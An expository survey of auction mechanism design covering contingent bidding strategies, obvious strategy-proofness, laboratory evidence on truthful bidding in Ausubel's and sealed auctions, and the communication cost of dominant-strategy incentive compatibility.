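Some contingent strategies are expensive for the bidder who uses them. Suppose Bob values a single item at 9 and plans to bid 9 if Ann bids 10, and 0 otherwise. If she bids 5, he gives up a profit of 4. Ann might reasonably doubt that he would follow the plan, so a guarantee against such plans may not be worth much to her.

But if the item were worth nothing to Bob, he could follow the same plan at no cost, since he would never pay anything. In the example with two items, his threat even earned him 8. A designer could try to rule out only the plans that a self-interested rival might carry out, but Ann would then need to know what the items are worth to Bob to tell which plans to worry about, and the guarantee was meant to spare her that. Dominance avoids the problem by also covering plans that would leave Bob worse off, which is more protection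 than the argument from threats requires.

### Private messages to the auctioneer

The examples of contingent strategies assume that bidders can read one another's messages. If Ann gave her bid privately to the auctioneer, Bob couldn't react to it, and bidding in turn would be no different from a sealed auction.

Dobzinski and colleagues reply that this requires bidders to trust that the auctioneer won't pass on their messages and that nobody can intercept them. The auctioneer may have a reason to leak a bid. In a second-price auction, a seller who tells Bob that Ann bid 10 earns more if Bob then bids 9 instead of a lower amount. When everyone bids at once, Bob can't use a leak because he has already bid.

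A bidder can also infer something about other bidders' answers from the auctioneer's questions, without seeing them. If the auctioneer divides many identical units by binary search, the quantity Bob has to value next depends on Ann's earlier answers.

Private messages sometimes make dominant strategies possible. In 2003, Yair Bartal, Rica Gonen and Noam Nisan designed an auction for several copies of each item. Dobzinski and colleagues say that this auction can have dominant strategies when messages are private but not when they are public. It was the only combinatorial auction in which they knew how to take advantage of private messages, and they left the general question open.

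### Obvious strategy-proofness

Another criticism of dominance is that it is too weak, because bidders may not realise that honesty is their best strategy. Bidders in laboratory experiments often overbid in sealed second-price auctions. Ron adds that sellers rarely use this format and far more often use ascending auctions, which give the same result.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any deviation, starting from the point where the two first differ. In the notation used earlier, the honest strategy $s_i(v_i)$ must satisfy

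$$\min_{t_{-i}} u_i(v_i;\, s_i(v_i),\, t_{-i}) \;\ge\; \max_{t'_{-i}} u_i(v_i;\, t_i,\, t'_{-i})$$

for every deviation $t_i$. The minimum and maximum cover all strategies of the others that lead to the point where $s_i(v_i)$ and $t_i$ first differ. Ordinary dominance compares the two strategies against the same behaviour by the others, but here the others may behave differently on each side. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every bidder has an obviously dominant strategy at every valuation in the class. Li interprets the condition as describing which dominant strategies a person with limited reasoning ability can recognise.

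Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, gives an example of the reasoning that a sealed auction requires. Suppose an object is worth $3.50 to you. You may bid any whole number of dollars up to 7, and nobody wins if the top bid is tied. Your dominant bid is $4. Bidding $7 instead changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, and in each case you would win at a price above $3.50. You have to work through the cases to see that $4 is better. It isn't obviously better, because a bid of $4 might win nothing, while a bid of $7 might win the object for free.

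In an ascending auction, you only have to decide whether to stay or leave at the current price. Leaving earns nothing. While the price is below your value, you can't lose money by staying if you plan to leave when the price reaches your value. Once the price is above your value, staying can't earn you a profit. Bidding honestly, which means staying until the price reaches your value, is therefore an obviously dominant strategy.

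Posted prices also meet Li's standard, since a buyer knows the outcome of each choice. Sealed VCG auctions and the extended parallel second-price auction don't meet it, because an honest bidder may win nothing, while an exaggerated bid might have won something cheaply if the others had bid low.

Zhang argues that Li's test doesn't always match what people find easy. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 5 and receive their own number plus 10 times the other's. Picking 5 is plainly best, but it isn't obviously dominant, because it may earn only 5 while picking 0 may earn 50. Conversely, if White has a winning strategy in chess, the game is obviously strategy-proof for White, even though that strategy is hard to find. Zhang suggests that people may instead compare similar strategies, such as bids one dollar apart. In the sealed auction, bids of $4 and $3 give different results only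 if the highest rival bid is exactly $3.

Others think Li's test is too weak. In 2023, Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan proposed a stricter version in which bidders can't rely on their own plans for later moves. An ascending auction fails this test because staying in is safe only for someone who will remember to leave in time. A posted price passes because the buyer makes only one choice.

### What obvious strategy-proofness costs

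For additive bidders, separate sealed second-price auctions achieve the best possible welfare in dominant strategies. Ron proves that deterministic obviously strategy-proof mechanisms do far worse. With m items and n bidders, they can't guarantee more than 1/min(m, n) of the best possible welfare, which is 1% with 100 items and 100 bidders. An ascending auction that sells all the items as one lot achieves this bound.

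The same limit applies to unit-demand bidders, who value a bundle only as much as their favourite item in it. Unit-demand valuations satisfy gross substitutes, so the limit also applies to that class and to the larger classes containing it, including submodular, XOS and general monotone valuations. Ron assumes that honest bidders never lose money and that the auctioneer never pays them, but places no limit on communication or computation. Private channels don't help either, because obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can implement with public messages any rule they can implement with private ones.

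The difficulty arises with the first bidder to send a meaningful message. The auctioneer then knows nothing about the other bidders, who may value every item much more highly. Telling the truth may therefore gain this bidder nothing, while lying may win an item cheaply if the others want little. An ascending auction for a single lot avoids this problem because a bidder's only alternative to staying in is to leave with nothing.

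Ron found an exception for additive bidders whose value for each item is 0, a fixed low amount or a fixed high amount. Suppose these values are 0, 3 and 5, and the seller charges 3 for every item. Bidders first take turns buying the items they value at 5, and then the items they value at 3. They profit only from the items they value at 5, so they have no reason to wait or to buy anything else. Welfare is as high as possible, because an item goes to someone who values it at 3 only if nobody values it at 5.

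Randomisation makes a large difference. In *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron and Schoepflin, 2025), the auctioneer picks at random from deterministic mechanisms that are each obviously strategy-proof. Bidders therefore have an obviously dominant strategy whichever mechanism the auctioneer picks, and don't have to think about probabilities.

In a simple version for additive bidders, a coin toss assigns each bidder to a sample or a buying group. Sampled bidders report their values but can't win anything, so lying gains them nothing. The auctioneer prices each item at the highest value in the sample, and bidders in the buying group buy what they like. For each item, the chance that the bidder with the second-highest value is in the sample and the bidder with the highest value isn't is 1/4. In that case, the bidder with the highest value buys the item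 at the second-highest value. Expected welfare is therefore at least a quarter of the best possible.

The table gives approximation ratios as factors above 1. In the last row, the items are identical and the number each bidder wants is private information.

| Bidders | VCG | Best deterministic obviously strategy-proof mechanism | Best randomised one known | Limit for randomised ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
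| Additive | 1 | m or n, whichever is smaller | 4 | 8/7 |
| Unit-demand | 1 | m or n, whichever is smaller | about 2.72 | 8/7 |
| Single-minded, identical items | 1 | m or n, whichever is smaller | 400 | 1.2 |

A limit of 8/7 means that even a randomised mechanism can't guarantee more than 87.5% of the best possible welfare, while VCG achieves all of it. The gaps between the last two columns are wide, so the true welfare loss is uncertain. With only two bidders and two items, Ron and Schoepflin achieve a ratio of 4/3 in all three settings.

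Obvious strategy-proofness looks better by comparison for richer classes of valuations, where full VCG reports would be too long. Ron and Schoepflin observe that the best known randomised dominant-strategy mechanisms with polynomial communication are already obviously strategy-proof. It is still unknown whether any obviously strategy-proof mechanism achieves a constant approximation ratio for submodular or subadditive bidders.

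## Whether bidders bid more truthfully when truth is dominant

If dominant strategies are easier to follow, people should bid more truthfully when they have one. Kagel and Levin (2006), in *Implementing Efficient Multi-Object Auction Institutions*, write that the mechanism design literature takes this for granted, and they agree that it's right for fully rational bidders. They tested it on real bidders, using an auction whose incentive guarantee depends on whether the auctioneer announces when bidders drop out.

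### Ausubel's auction

In *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (2004), Ausubel proposed a way to sell identical units at a rising price. At each price, bidders say how many units they still want. If a bidder's rivals together want fewer units than are for sale, the bidder "clinches" the difference and pays the current price for it. The auction ends when total demand no longer exceeds supply.

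Suppose there are two units for sale. Ann values a first unit at 10 and a second at 6, and Bob values them at 8 and 3. Both start by asking for two. At a price of 3, Bob drops his request for a second unit, so Ann clinches one for 3. At 6, Ann drops her request for a second unit, so Bob clinches one for 6 and the auction ends. Ann earns 7 and Bob earns 2, as they would in a sealed VCG auction.

If the auctioneer keeps drop-outs secret until the end, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, provided that an extra unit is never worth more to a bidder than the one before. If the auctioneer announces them, Bob can react to Ann's bids. He might plan to give up a unit at once if she gives one up at a price of 1, and otherwise to ask for two units until the price reaches 9. If Ann bids honestly, she has to wait until 9 to clinch her unit, and earns 1. If she gives up a unit at 1, she gets the other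 for 1 and earns 9. Bob earns 7 if she gives up a unit at 1, and still earns 2 if she bids honestly.

Honest bidding remains an ex-post equilibrium, because an honest Bob would give up his second unit at 3 whatever Ann did. Bob's plan is also risky, because if Ann left altogether at a price of 7, he would have to pay 7 for a second unit worth 3. Ausubel assumes that bidders can't rule out any of the possible valuations, and that they repeatedly discard every strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Under these assumptions, only the outcome of honest bidding survives. Kagel and Levin therefore compared dominance with a fairly strong form of ex-post equilibrium, and they leave open whether their result would extend to weaker forms.

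### Sealed bids, a silent clock and an announced clock

Of the 64 subjects, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, 20 took part in a sealed VCG auction, 28 in Ausubel's auction with secret drop-outs, and 16 in Ausubel's auction with announced drop-outs. Each market had four bidders who could each win up to two units. For every auction, subjects got new rivals and new random values between $0 and $7.50. After two practice rounds, they bid for real money in 12 auctions of two units, then 12 of three units, then another 12 of two.

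In both clock auctions, the price rose by 25 cents every three seconds. In the announced version, the screen showed every drop-out as it happened, any units the bidder had clinched, and the profit on them. In the secret version, bidders learned nothing until the clock reached $7.50. In the table, a bid is truthful if it was within about 12.5 cents of the bidder's value or, on a clock, at one of the two price steps around it. The table excludes bids that won a unit, because a bidder who clinched a unit didn't show how high they would have gone. Welfare is a percentage of the highest possible.

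| | Sealed bids | Clock, drop-outs secret | Clock, drop-outs announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for honest bidders | Dominant-strategy | Dominant-strategy | Ex-post |
| Truthful bids for the first unit, auctions 1–12 | 18% | 43% | 83% |
| Auctions 13–24 | 13% | 52% | 83% |
| Auctions 25–36 | 23% | 57% | 78% |
| Truthful bids for the second unit, auctions 1–12 | 17% | 45% | 76% |
| Auctions 13–24 | 22% | 60% | 68% |
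| Auctions 25–36 | 21% | 51% | 56% |
| Welfare, auctions 1–12 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Auctions 13–24 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Auctions 25–36 | 96.9% | 96.8% | 98.8% |

The auction with the weakest guarantee did best on both measures in every block. The small welfare differences understate the differences in bidding, because many bidding errors don't change who wins. Kagel and Levin calculate that completely random bids would achieve about 60% of the maximum welfare, and random bids at or below each bidder's value about 92%. The sealed auction started only 3 percentage points above the 92% figure.

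The announced auction's lead over the sealed auction was statistically significant throughout. Its lead over the secret clock shrank with practice, and by the last 12 auctions the differences in truthful bidding were no longer significant. For the second unit, this was partly because bidding in the announced auction got worse. The test was also weak by then, because eight of the 16 subjects in the announced auction had left when the session overran. The difference in welfare remained significant.

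All the data on the announced auction come from one session. Kagel and Levin treat each subject as a separate observation, although subjects in a session bid against one another and could have influenced each other's behaviour. They defend this by citing similar results from their earlier study with Scott Kinross, in which each subject faced only computers and so couldn't affect the others.

Other researchers have found similar bidding, but not always the same gain in welfare. Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm also found that Ausubel's auction did better than a sealed one when two bidders each valued both units equally. Alejandro Manelli, Martin Sefton and Benjamin Wilner found overbidding in the sealed auction and more truthful bidding in Ausubel's, but no difference in welfare. Kagel and Levin suspect this was because the study included far fewer auctions and only six possible values, so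 errors were less likely to change the winner.

### Different mistakes under the same guarantee

Bidders in the sealed auction mostly bid too much. Depending on the block, 58% to 71% of losing bids for the first unit were above the bidder's value. When bidders won a first unit, they paid more than it was worth to them 18% to 29% of the time. Subjects had little reason to notice, because a bidder who bids too much often still wins at a profitable price, and these subjects took home $23.90 on average.

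With the secret clock, bidders at first made the opposite mistake, and 48% of their bids for the first unit in the first 12 auctions were below its value. Some of this came from the wording of the instructions. The study with computer rivals tested the secret clock auction with two sets of instructions, one using the terms from the sealed auction and the other describing "clinching". With three computer rivals, 47% of bids were more than 25 cents too high and 17% too low under the sealed-bid terms, compared with 19% too high and 34% too low under the clinching terms. The rules and the dominant strategy were the same in both, so these bidders clearly weren't choosing their bids on the basis of dominance alone.

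### Ease of seeing the dominant strategy

Single-item auctions allow a cleaner comparison. Honest bidding is dominant in both the sealed second-price auction and the rising-price auction, so any difference in behaviour between them must have another cause. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, ran both auctions with bidders who knew their own values. A high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. Prices in the sealed auction stayed above what honest bidding would produce, but bidders in the rising-price auction adopted the dominant strategy almost immediately.

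Li found the same difference in 2017 and attributed it to obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter standard that requires the worst result of honesty to be at least as good as the best result of deviating. Li also had subjects either take turns choosing from a set of prizes or submit ranked lists from which a computer chose for them. Only taking turns is obviously strategy-proof. Zhang reports that 93% of games ended in the dominant-strategy outcome when subjects took turns, and 64% when they submitted lists.

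Obviousness can't explain Kagel and Levin's results, though, because none of their three auctions is obviously strategy-proof for a bidder who wants two units. In the earlier example, Ann might win nothing by bidding honestly, but if she gave up her second unit at a price of 1 and Bob left at once, she might win the first for 1.

Obviousness seems to matter less than Li's comparison suggests, even for a single item. In a 2022 experiment that Zhang reviews, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch changed one feature at a time between the sealed auction and the rising-price auction.

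| Change | Share of the total reduction in bidding errors |
|---|---|
| Bidders submit sealed bids, then watch a clock work out the result | About half |
| Bidders decide live on the clock, without seeing rivals leave | A further 12%, not statistically significant |
| Bidders also see rivals leave | Almost 40% |

The first change removed about half of the errors, although it left the strategic situation the same as in the sealed auction. Only the second change makes honest bidding obviously dominant, and it had the smallest effect.

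Zhang thinks the clock helps because it draws attention to how neighbouring bids compare, one price at a time. But subjects also learn what their sealed bid does by watching the clock carry it out. The benefit appeared about one round later than with live bidding, which fits both explanations, and Zhang acknowledges that the experiment can't separate them.

Explaining the incentives better doesn't seem to be enough to make bidders bid truthfully. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas told bidders in a sealed second-price auction that their rivals' bids set a price, and that their own bid only determined whether they bought at that price. According to Zhang, these bidders bid no more honestly than those given a standard description of the rules. Kagel and Levin found earlier that telling bidders outright what the dominant strategy is leads to more honest bids, but many bidders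 still don't follow it.

### Feedback during the auction

Kagel and Levin's explanation is that bidders learn from what they see as the price rises. A single-item clock auction ends when only one bidder is left, so seeing the clock still running reminds bidders to stay in while the price is below their value and leave once it is above. The secret version of Ausubel's auction gives no such signal, because the clock always runs to its highest price, even if all the units were sold long before.

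Kagel and Levin tested a single-item clock auction that hid drop-outs but stopped as soon as one bidder remained. The 13 subjects often overbid at first, though less than is typical in sealed auctions, and their errors had almost disappeared in the last 15 of the 37 rounds. In the 1987 experiment, where bidders could also see others drop out, errors became rare almost immediately. Kagel and Levin conclude that bidders learn mainly from the stopping rule and learn faster when drop-outs are announced.

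An experiment by Ronald Harstad suggests that yes-or-no questions aren't enough to get bidders to bid truthfully without this feedback. Before a sealed second-price auction, Harstad gave bidders a list of prices and had them mark each as acceptable or not. Their bids were below their values on average and varied widely.

In a single-item auction, showing drop-outs doesn't weaken the guarantee, since rivals still can't reward a bidder for leaving early. The improvement that Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found from showing them must therefore come from the information. In Ausubel's auction, announcing drop-outs both provides information and makes contingent strategies possible, and Kagel and Levin measured only the combined effect. The weaker guarantee may have made bidding less truthful, but if so, the information increased truthfulness by more.

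### Evidence from matching and rationing

Zhang's October 2026 review of the experimental evidence lists no replication of Kagel and Levin's three-way comparison, but it includes experiments without money payments in which a weaker guarantee again led to better results. When students submit ranked lists of colleges to the deferred acceptance procedure, ranking them honestly is a dominant strategy. In an alternative version, students apply to one college at a time and see each result before applying again. Applying to their favourite remaining college is then an equilibrium strategy but not a dominant one. Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov found in 2020 that more students behaved straightforwardly in this version, and that it more often produced stable matches, in which no student and college would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

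In 2024, Bó and Hakimov studied top trading cycles, a procedure in which people trade their priorities for objects. Participants either ranked all the objects, which makes honesty a dominant strategy, or repeatedly picked one from a menu, which makes it only an equilibrium strategy. Picking from menus raised the rate of honest play from 35% to 55% under one priority structure and from 56% to 67% under another. An obviously strategy-proof version, which offers a stronger guarantee, reached 77% under the second structure. But participants didn't get better objects, and that version was also easier to understand, so the stronger guarantee may not explain the increase in honest play.

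A 2026 experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez shows that more honest choices don't always improve outcomes. They divided a good among people who each wanted a particular amount of it. An obviously strategy-proof procedure asked participants step by step whether to stop or let their share change by another unit. Compared with asking people how much they wanted, this procedure led to more choices consistent with the dominant strategy but didn't produce the intended division more often. The experimenters attribute this to mistakes accumulating over the several decisions each person had to make.

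### Rivals outside the ex-post guarantee

The main argument for dominance concerns rivals who react in ways no honest bidder would, as Bob did when he threatened to hold on to two units. None of these experiments deliberately put subjects up against such a rival. The rivals in Kagel and Levin's main experiment were other students. In the study with Kinross, they were computers that always bid their values, and the subjects knew this.

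The students made many mistakes, but most mistakes don't undermine the ex-post guarantee. A rival who always bids $1 too much bids like an honest bidder with higher values, so the guarantee still holds. It fails when a rival's bids depend on what others do. Kagel and Levin measured how far bids were from values, not whether bidders responded to one another's drop-outs. Subjects also had little opportunity to make threats, because they faced new rivals in each auction and couldn't build a reputation for carrying them out.

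The central worry about ex-post mechanisms is therefore untested in the laboratory. An experimenter could test it by programming a computer rival to follow a plan like Bob's, telling subjects about the plan, and running Ausubel's auction with and without announced drop-outs. Honest bidding would cost subjects money only in the announced version, so the experiment would show how many of them stop bidding honestly because of the threat.

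## The communication cost of making truthfulness dominant

Experiments can show how much a dominant strategy helps bidders, but how much extra communication it requires is a mathematical question that few people have studied. At the end of 2025, Qiu and colleagues listed only two papers on the communication complexity of dominant-strategy mechanisms, one by Rubinstein and colleagues and one by Dobzinski and colleagues.

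### Three costs of one rule

Most research on communication in auctions sets a goal, such as half of the best possible welfare, and compares the shortest protocol that reaches it with the shortest truthful one. The two protocols may carry out different rules, because some rules aren't truthful with any payments. A rule that gives an item to the lowest bidder is an example. Rubinstein and colleagues keep the rule the same. For a truthful rule f, they compare three costs:

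- CC(f) is the least communication that determines the outcome if everyone follows the protocol.
- CC<sup>EPIC</sup>(f) is the least communication that determines the outcome together with payments that make honesty an ex-post equilibrium.
- CC<sup>DSIC</sup>(f) is the least communication that does this with honesty as a dominant strategy.

An ex-post protocol has to determine the outcome, and every dominant-strategy protocol is also an ex-post one, so

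$$CC(f) \;\le\; CC^{EPIC}(f) \;\le\; CC^{DSIC}(f).$$

Both gaps are at most exponential. Fadel and Segal convert a b-bit protocol into a one-shot protocol of at most $2^b - 1$ bits by having bidders state complete plans of action. Adding payments takes little extra communication, and the ex-post and dominant-strategy guarantees coincide in a one-shot protocol, so achieving the dominant-strategy guarantee takes at most about $2^b$ bits.

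This limit applies to both gaps combined, so if the payments alone raise the cost to about $2^b$, dominance can't add much more. So Rubinstein and colleagues use two different rules to show that each gap can be exponential.

### When payments cost more than the outcome

Fadel and Segal showed that CC<sup>EPIC</sup> can exceed CC and asked by how much. In 2013, Moshe Babaioff and co-authors found a gap that grows in proportion to the number of bidders, so it is small with only two. The example in which Bob knows a string of n bits shows an exponential gap even with two bidders. Shahar Dobzinski and Shiri Ron independently found a similar example, and both papers appeared on the same day in December 2020.

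In this example, Bob doesn't care about the outcome. Ann's type consists of a position i in Bob's string and one of the four rows below, where ε = $2^{-n}$. Every outcome other than i and i + 1 is infinitely bad for her.

| Ann's type | Value of outcome i | Value of outcome i + 1 | Outcome if Bob's bit i is 0 | Outcome if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low A | ε | 0 | i | i |
| Low B | 0 | ε | i + 1 | i |
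| High A | ε | $2^i$ | i + 1 | i |
| High B | 0 | $2^i + ε$ | i + 1 | i + 1 |

If Bob's bit is 0, Low A must accept outcome i and Low B must accept i + 1, although each could get the other's outcome by lying. Both are nearly indifferent between the two outcomes, so Ann's payments for them can differ by at most ε. If the bit is 1, High A must accept outcome i although i + 1 is worth $2^i$ to her, so outcome i + 1 must cost at least $2^i - ε$ more. High B must still be willing to pay for i + 1, so it can cost at most $2^i + ε$ more.

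These differences add up. For example, if n = 4, the string is 1011 and outcome 1 is free, then outcomes 2 and 3 each cost 2, outcome 4 costs 10 and outcome 5 costs 26, ignoring the tiny ε. Each of the 16 possible strings gives a different price for outcome 5.

Low A at position 1 always gets outcome 1, and High B at position n always gets outcome n + 1. Running an ex-post protocol once with each type would reveal the difference between the two payments, and therefore Bob's string. The two runs together must take at least n bits, so the protocol needs at least n/2 bits. With a string of 1,000 bits, Ann can send her type in 12 bits and Bob can settle the outcome with one more, but an ex-post protocol needs at least 500 bits.

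Making truthfulness dominant adds almost no communication here. If Ann sends her type and Bob sends his string at the same time, they use 1,012 bits, and truthfulness is a dominant strategy.

With two bidders, this kind of gap requires payments with many digits. Once both know the outcome, each can state the other's payment, so the extra communication is at most the length of the payments. The rule itself can be an ordinary one, since Rubinstein and colleagues can give Bob values for the outcomes that make f the welfare-maximising rule, with VCG payments. But Fadel and Segal proved that if all values have low precision, payments add only slightly to the communication needed to maximise welfare. In the auctions below, each value fits into a modest number of bits, so VCG payments add little communication, and any large increase comes from requiring truthfulness to be dominant.

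### When dominance costs more than payments

The example for the other gap builds on the Index problem from communication complexity. Bob has a long table of bits, Ann has a position in the table, and they want to find the bit at that position. If Ann announces the position first, Bob can answer with one bit. If they must send their messages at the same time, Bob has to send essentially the whole table.

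Rubinstein and colleagues turn this into an auction of m items. Ann values one half of the items at 4, the remaining half at 1, and every other half at 0. For every way of splitting the items into two halves, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The best allocation uses Ann's split, giving Bob the half he values and Ann the rest. With 20 items there are 92,378 possible splits, so Bob's valuation takes 92,378 bits to describe, one per split.

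Suppose Ann names her favourite half and Bob then says which half he wants. This procedure is ex-post incentive compatible without payments, but honesty isn't a dominant strategy for Ann. If Bob always asks for whichever half she names, she should name the one she likes less.

To fix this, Ann need only name her split without saying which half she prefers. Any other split would earn her nothing, and Bob can't tell from what she has written which half she prefers. Honesty is now a dominant strategy, and the auction takes only 18 bits.

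Now suppose there are two such auctions, each with its own 20 items, and Ann's utility is the sum of what she earns in each. She names both splits and then Bob chooses in both, which takes 36 bits in total. Truthful play is still an ex-post equilibrium, but Bob can reward Ann in one auction for lying in the other.

| What Ann names | Her value in auction 1 | Her value in auction 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
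| Her true split in both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Her true split in auction 1 and a false one in auction 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Bob plans to leave Ann the worse half in both auctions if she names one particular pair of splits. If she names a different split in auction 2, he plans to leave her a half she might prefer in auction 1. If that particular pair is her true one, she gains by lying. Holding the auctions one after the other doesn't prevent this, because Bob can make the later result depend on what Ann wrote in the earlier one.

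Rubinstein and colleagues prove that every dominant-strategy protocol for this rule requires communication exponential in m, whatever payments it uses. The proof can't always construct Bob's plan at the point where Ann first reveals information. For example, a protocol could begin by asking Bob whether he has one specific valuation. If he says yes, he has no choices left that could reward or punish her. The proof therefore has to find a point where Ann reveals information and Bob can still react to it.

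The valuations in this example are very artificial. Nothing similar happens in ordinary auctions with two bidders and a wide enough range of valuations.

### Counting the menus

Dobzinski defines the taxation complexity of a truthful rule as the number of bits needed to say which menu a bidder faces, out of all the menus that the other bidders' valuations could produce. If bidder i could face $|M^i|$ different menus under a rule A, then

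$$tax(A) = \max_i \log_2 |M^i|.$$

In a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are whole numbers from 0 to 15, each bidder faces one of 16 prices, so the taxation complexity is 4 bits. If there are only two possible menus, the taxation complexity is one bit, even if each menu lists a million prices.

For general valuations, the taxation complexity is at most the communication cost. The simplest proof assumes that every bundle has a finite price, and gives a bound that is one bit weaker. It adds a final step to the protocol in which Ann writes 1 if she made a profit and 0 if she didn't. For each menu she might face, it chooses valuations of the other bidders that produce the menu and gives Ann a valuation equal to it, so that a bundle with a price of 5 is worth 5 to her. This valuation is valid because we can assume that a menu charges nothing for the empty bundle and never charges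 less for a larger bundle. Ann can't make a profit, so the transcript ends in 0.

Suppose two different menus led to the same transcript. Each bidder's messages depend only on their own valuation and on what everyone has already written, so the transcript would stay the same, ending in 0, if Ann kept her valuation from one case while the others had theirs from the other. But some bundle has different prices on the two menus, say 5 and 3. If Ann values it at 5 and faces the price of 3, she can make a profit of 2. A truthful rule must give her at least that much, so she would write 1, which is a contradiction. Every menu therefore has its own transcript. A protocol with c bits, plus the added one, has at most $2^{c+1}$ transcripts, so the taxation complexity is at most c + 1.

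Dobzinski removes the extra bit and extends the result to narrower classes, where a menu may not be a valuation any bidder could have.

| The rule is truthful for | Limit on taxation complexity, if the protocol uses c bits |
|---|---|
| General valuations | c |
| Subadditive valuations | c |
| XOS valuations | m(c + 1) |
| Submodular valuations | dm(c + 1), where d is the number of different prices on the menus |

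He left open whether the dependence on d is necessary.

### Converting auctions with two bidders

When there are only two bidders, these limits give a short way to turn an ex-post protocol into a dominant-strategy one. Dobzinski's new protocol works as follows.

1. Ann and Bob each say, at the same time, which menu their valuation presents to the other.
2. Each names a favourite bundle from the menu they have received.
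3. They run the original protocol.
4. If everything they have written fits some pair of valuations, the original outcome stands. Otherwise, the first bidder whose messages fit no valuation gets nothing and pays nothing, and the other bidder receives the bundle they named at its menu price.

Ann can't influence her menu, because Bob chooses it before reading anything from her. If he later contradicts the menu, she gets her favourite bundle at the stated price. If he doesn't, the original protocol gives an honest Ann a bundle that is equally good for her at those prices. By lying she can only get another item on the same menu, or nothing, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

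For a single item, announcing the menus amounts to a sealed second-price auction. With many items, the original protocol is still needed because a bidder may have several equally good bundles, and the rule may choose among them in a complicated way. Dobzinski constructs a rule that has a taxation complexity of one bit but requires exponential communication, solely because of how it breaks ties.

The new protocol uses at most 2(tax(A) + m) + c bits. If the rule is truthful for general valuations, this bound is at most 3c + 2m. For example, a 1,000-bit protocol for 20 items becomes one of at most 3,040 bits, while the conversion that uses complete plans of action could take about $2^{1000}$ bits.

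The double auction with the halves has two bidders, but it doesn't contradict this result because its valuations are a small, very structured part of the general class and the rule has high taxation complexity.

### A third bidder

Dobzinski asked in 2016 whether the same is true for three bidders, and in 2022 he and his colleagues answered no. With two bidders, Bob's valuation alone determines Ann's menu, so he can announce it. With three, the menu can depend on both Bob's and Carol's valuations, so it is possible that neither of them knows it.

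In one example, only Ann can win item a, only Bob can win b and only Carol can win c, and nobody pays. The designer numbers all the bundles that contain exactly half the items, and the bidders' values decide who wins.

| Bidder | Whose value picks a numbered bundle | Who then decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, for item a | Bob's value for a | Ann wins a if Carol values that bundle at nothing |
| Bob, for item b | Carol's value for b | Bob wins b if Ann values that bundle at nothing |
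| Carol, for item c | Ann's value for c | Carol wins c if Bob values that bundle at nothing |

If a value is too large to be the number of a bundle, the item goes unsold. Suppose there are 20 items and each value takes 20 bits. The bidders first announce the three values that pick the bundles, and then each uses one bit to report whether the bundle they have to check is worth anything to them, for a total of 63 bits. No bidder's own valuation affects what they win, so honesty is an ex-post equilibrium.

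Truthfulness isn't dominant, because Carol sees Ann's reported value for item c before deciding whether Ann gets item a. Carol could plan to let Ann have item a only if that report is 7. If Ann's true value for item c is 12 and item a is worth something to her, she should lie and report 7.

To prevent this, the protocol would have to settle whether Ann wins a by the end of the first round in which her message depends on her valuation. If nobody has written anything informative before then, Bob and Carol have to settle it with simultaneous messages, which is the Index problem again. Carol doesn't yet know which bundle Bob's value picks out, so she has to report on essentially all 184,756 bundles of ten items. The same argument applies if Bob or Carol is the first to write something informative.

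The problem remains even with payments. If item a and the empty bundle are both still possible after each of two messages from Ann, a dominant-strategy protocol must charge her the same price for a after either message, and likewise for the empty bundle. If Ann's valuation makes her strictly prefer one of these results, Bob and Carol can act so that she gets the worse one after her honest message and the better one after the other message. Every dominant-strategy protocol for this rule therefore needs communication exponential in m, while the ex-post protocol needs an amount proportional to m.

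Ann faces only two possible menus here, one on which a is free and one on which she can't have it. So with more than two bidders, low taxation complexity isn't enough to ensure that the conversion takes little communication.

### Dividing identical units

The three-bidder rule is as contrived as the double auction, and no seller would use it. Dobzinski and colleagues also study two ordinary problems where the goal is to maximise welfare and ex-post protocols need little communication. One is the sale of identical units when each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

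Suppose there are four units, which add 10, 7, 4 and 1 to Ann's value, in that order, and 9, 6, 3 and 2 to Bob's. The four largest of these numbers are 10, 9, 7 and 6, so each bidder should get two units, for a welfare of 32. If Bob had all four units, he would gain 3 + 2 = 5, so Ann's VCG payment is 5. If Ann had all four, she would gain 4 + 1 = 5, so Bob also pays 5. Ann's utility is 17 − 5 = 12, and Bob's is 15 − 5 = 10.

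An auctioneer can find this division without asking for all eight numbers. Each row below compares what one more unit would add for Ann with what it would add for Bob.

| Comparison | Ann | Bob | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's first unit or Bob's fourth | 10 | 2 | Ann |
| Ann's second or Bob's third | 7 | 3 | Ann |
| Ann's third or Bob's second | 4 | 6 | Bob |
| Ann's fourth or Bob's first | 1 | 9 | Bob |

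Ann's numbers fall from row to row and Bob's rise, so the higher number switches from Ann's to Bob's only once. A binary search starting near the middle finds the switch. In the second row, 7 is more than 3, so Ann should get at least two units. In the third row, 4 is less than 6, so she shouldn't get a third. With a million units, 20 comparisons are enough. Each bidder then states how much value the units they didn't win would have added for them, and the other bidder pays that amount.

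The units that Bob doesn't win affect only Ann's payment, and he states their value after seeing her earlier answers. Suppose the bidders write their numbers for each comparison at the same time, and Bob has written 3 for his third unit. His fourth could then add anything from 0 to 3, so he can claim any total from 3 to 6 for the two.

| Ann's number for her second unit | Bob's claim for his last two units | Ann's utility |
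|---|---|---|
| 7 (honest) | 6 | 17 − 6 = 11 |
| 8 | 3 | 17 − 3 = 14 |

If Bob follows this plan, Ann gains 3 by lying. As with second-price bids made in turn, the auctioneer can't detect the plan from the record. The plan also costs Bob nothing, since he gets two units for 5 either way. If Bob were honest, he would claim 5 whatever Ann wrote, and she would gain nothing from this lie.

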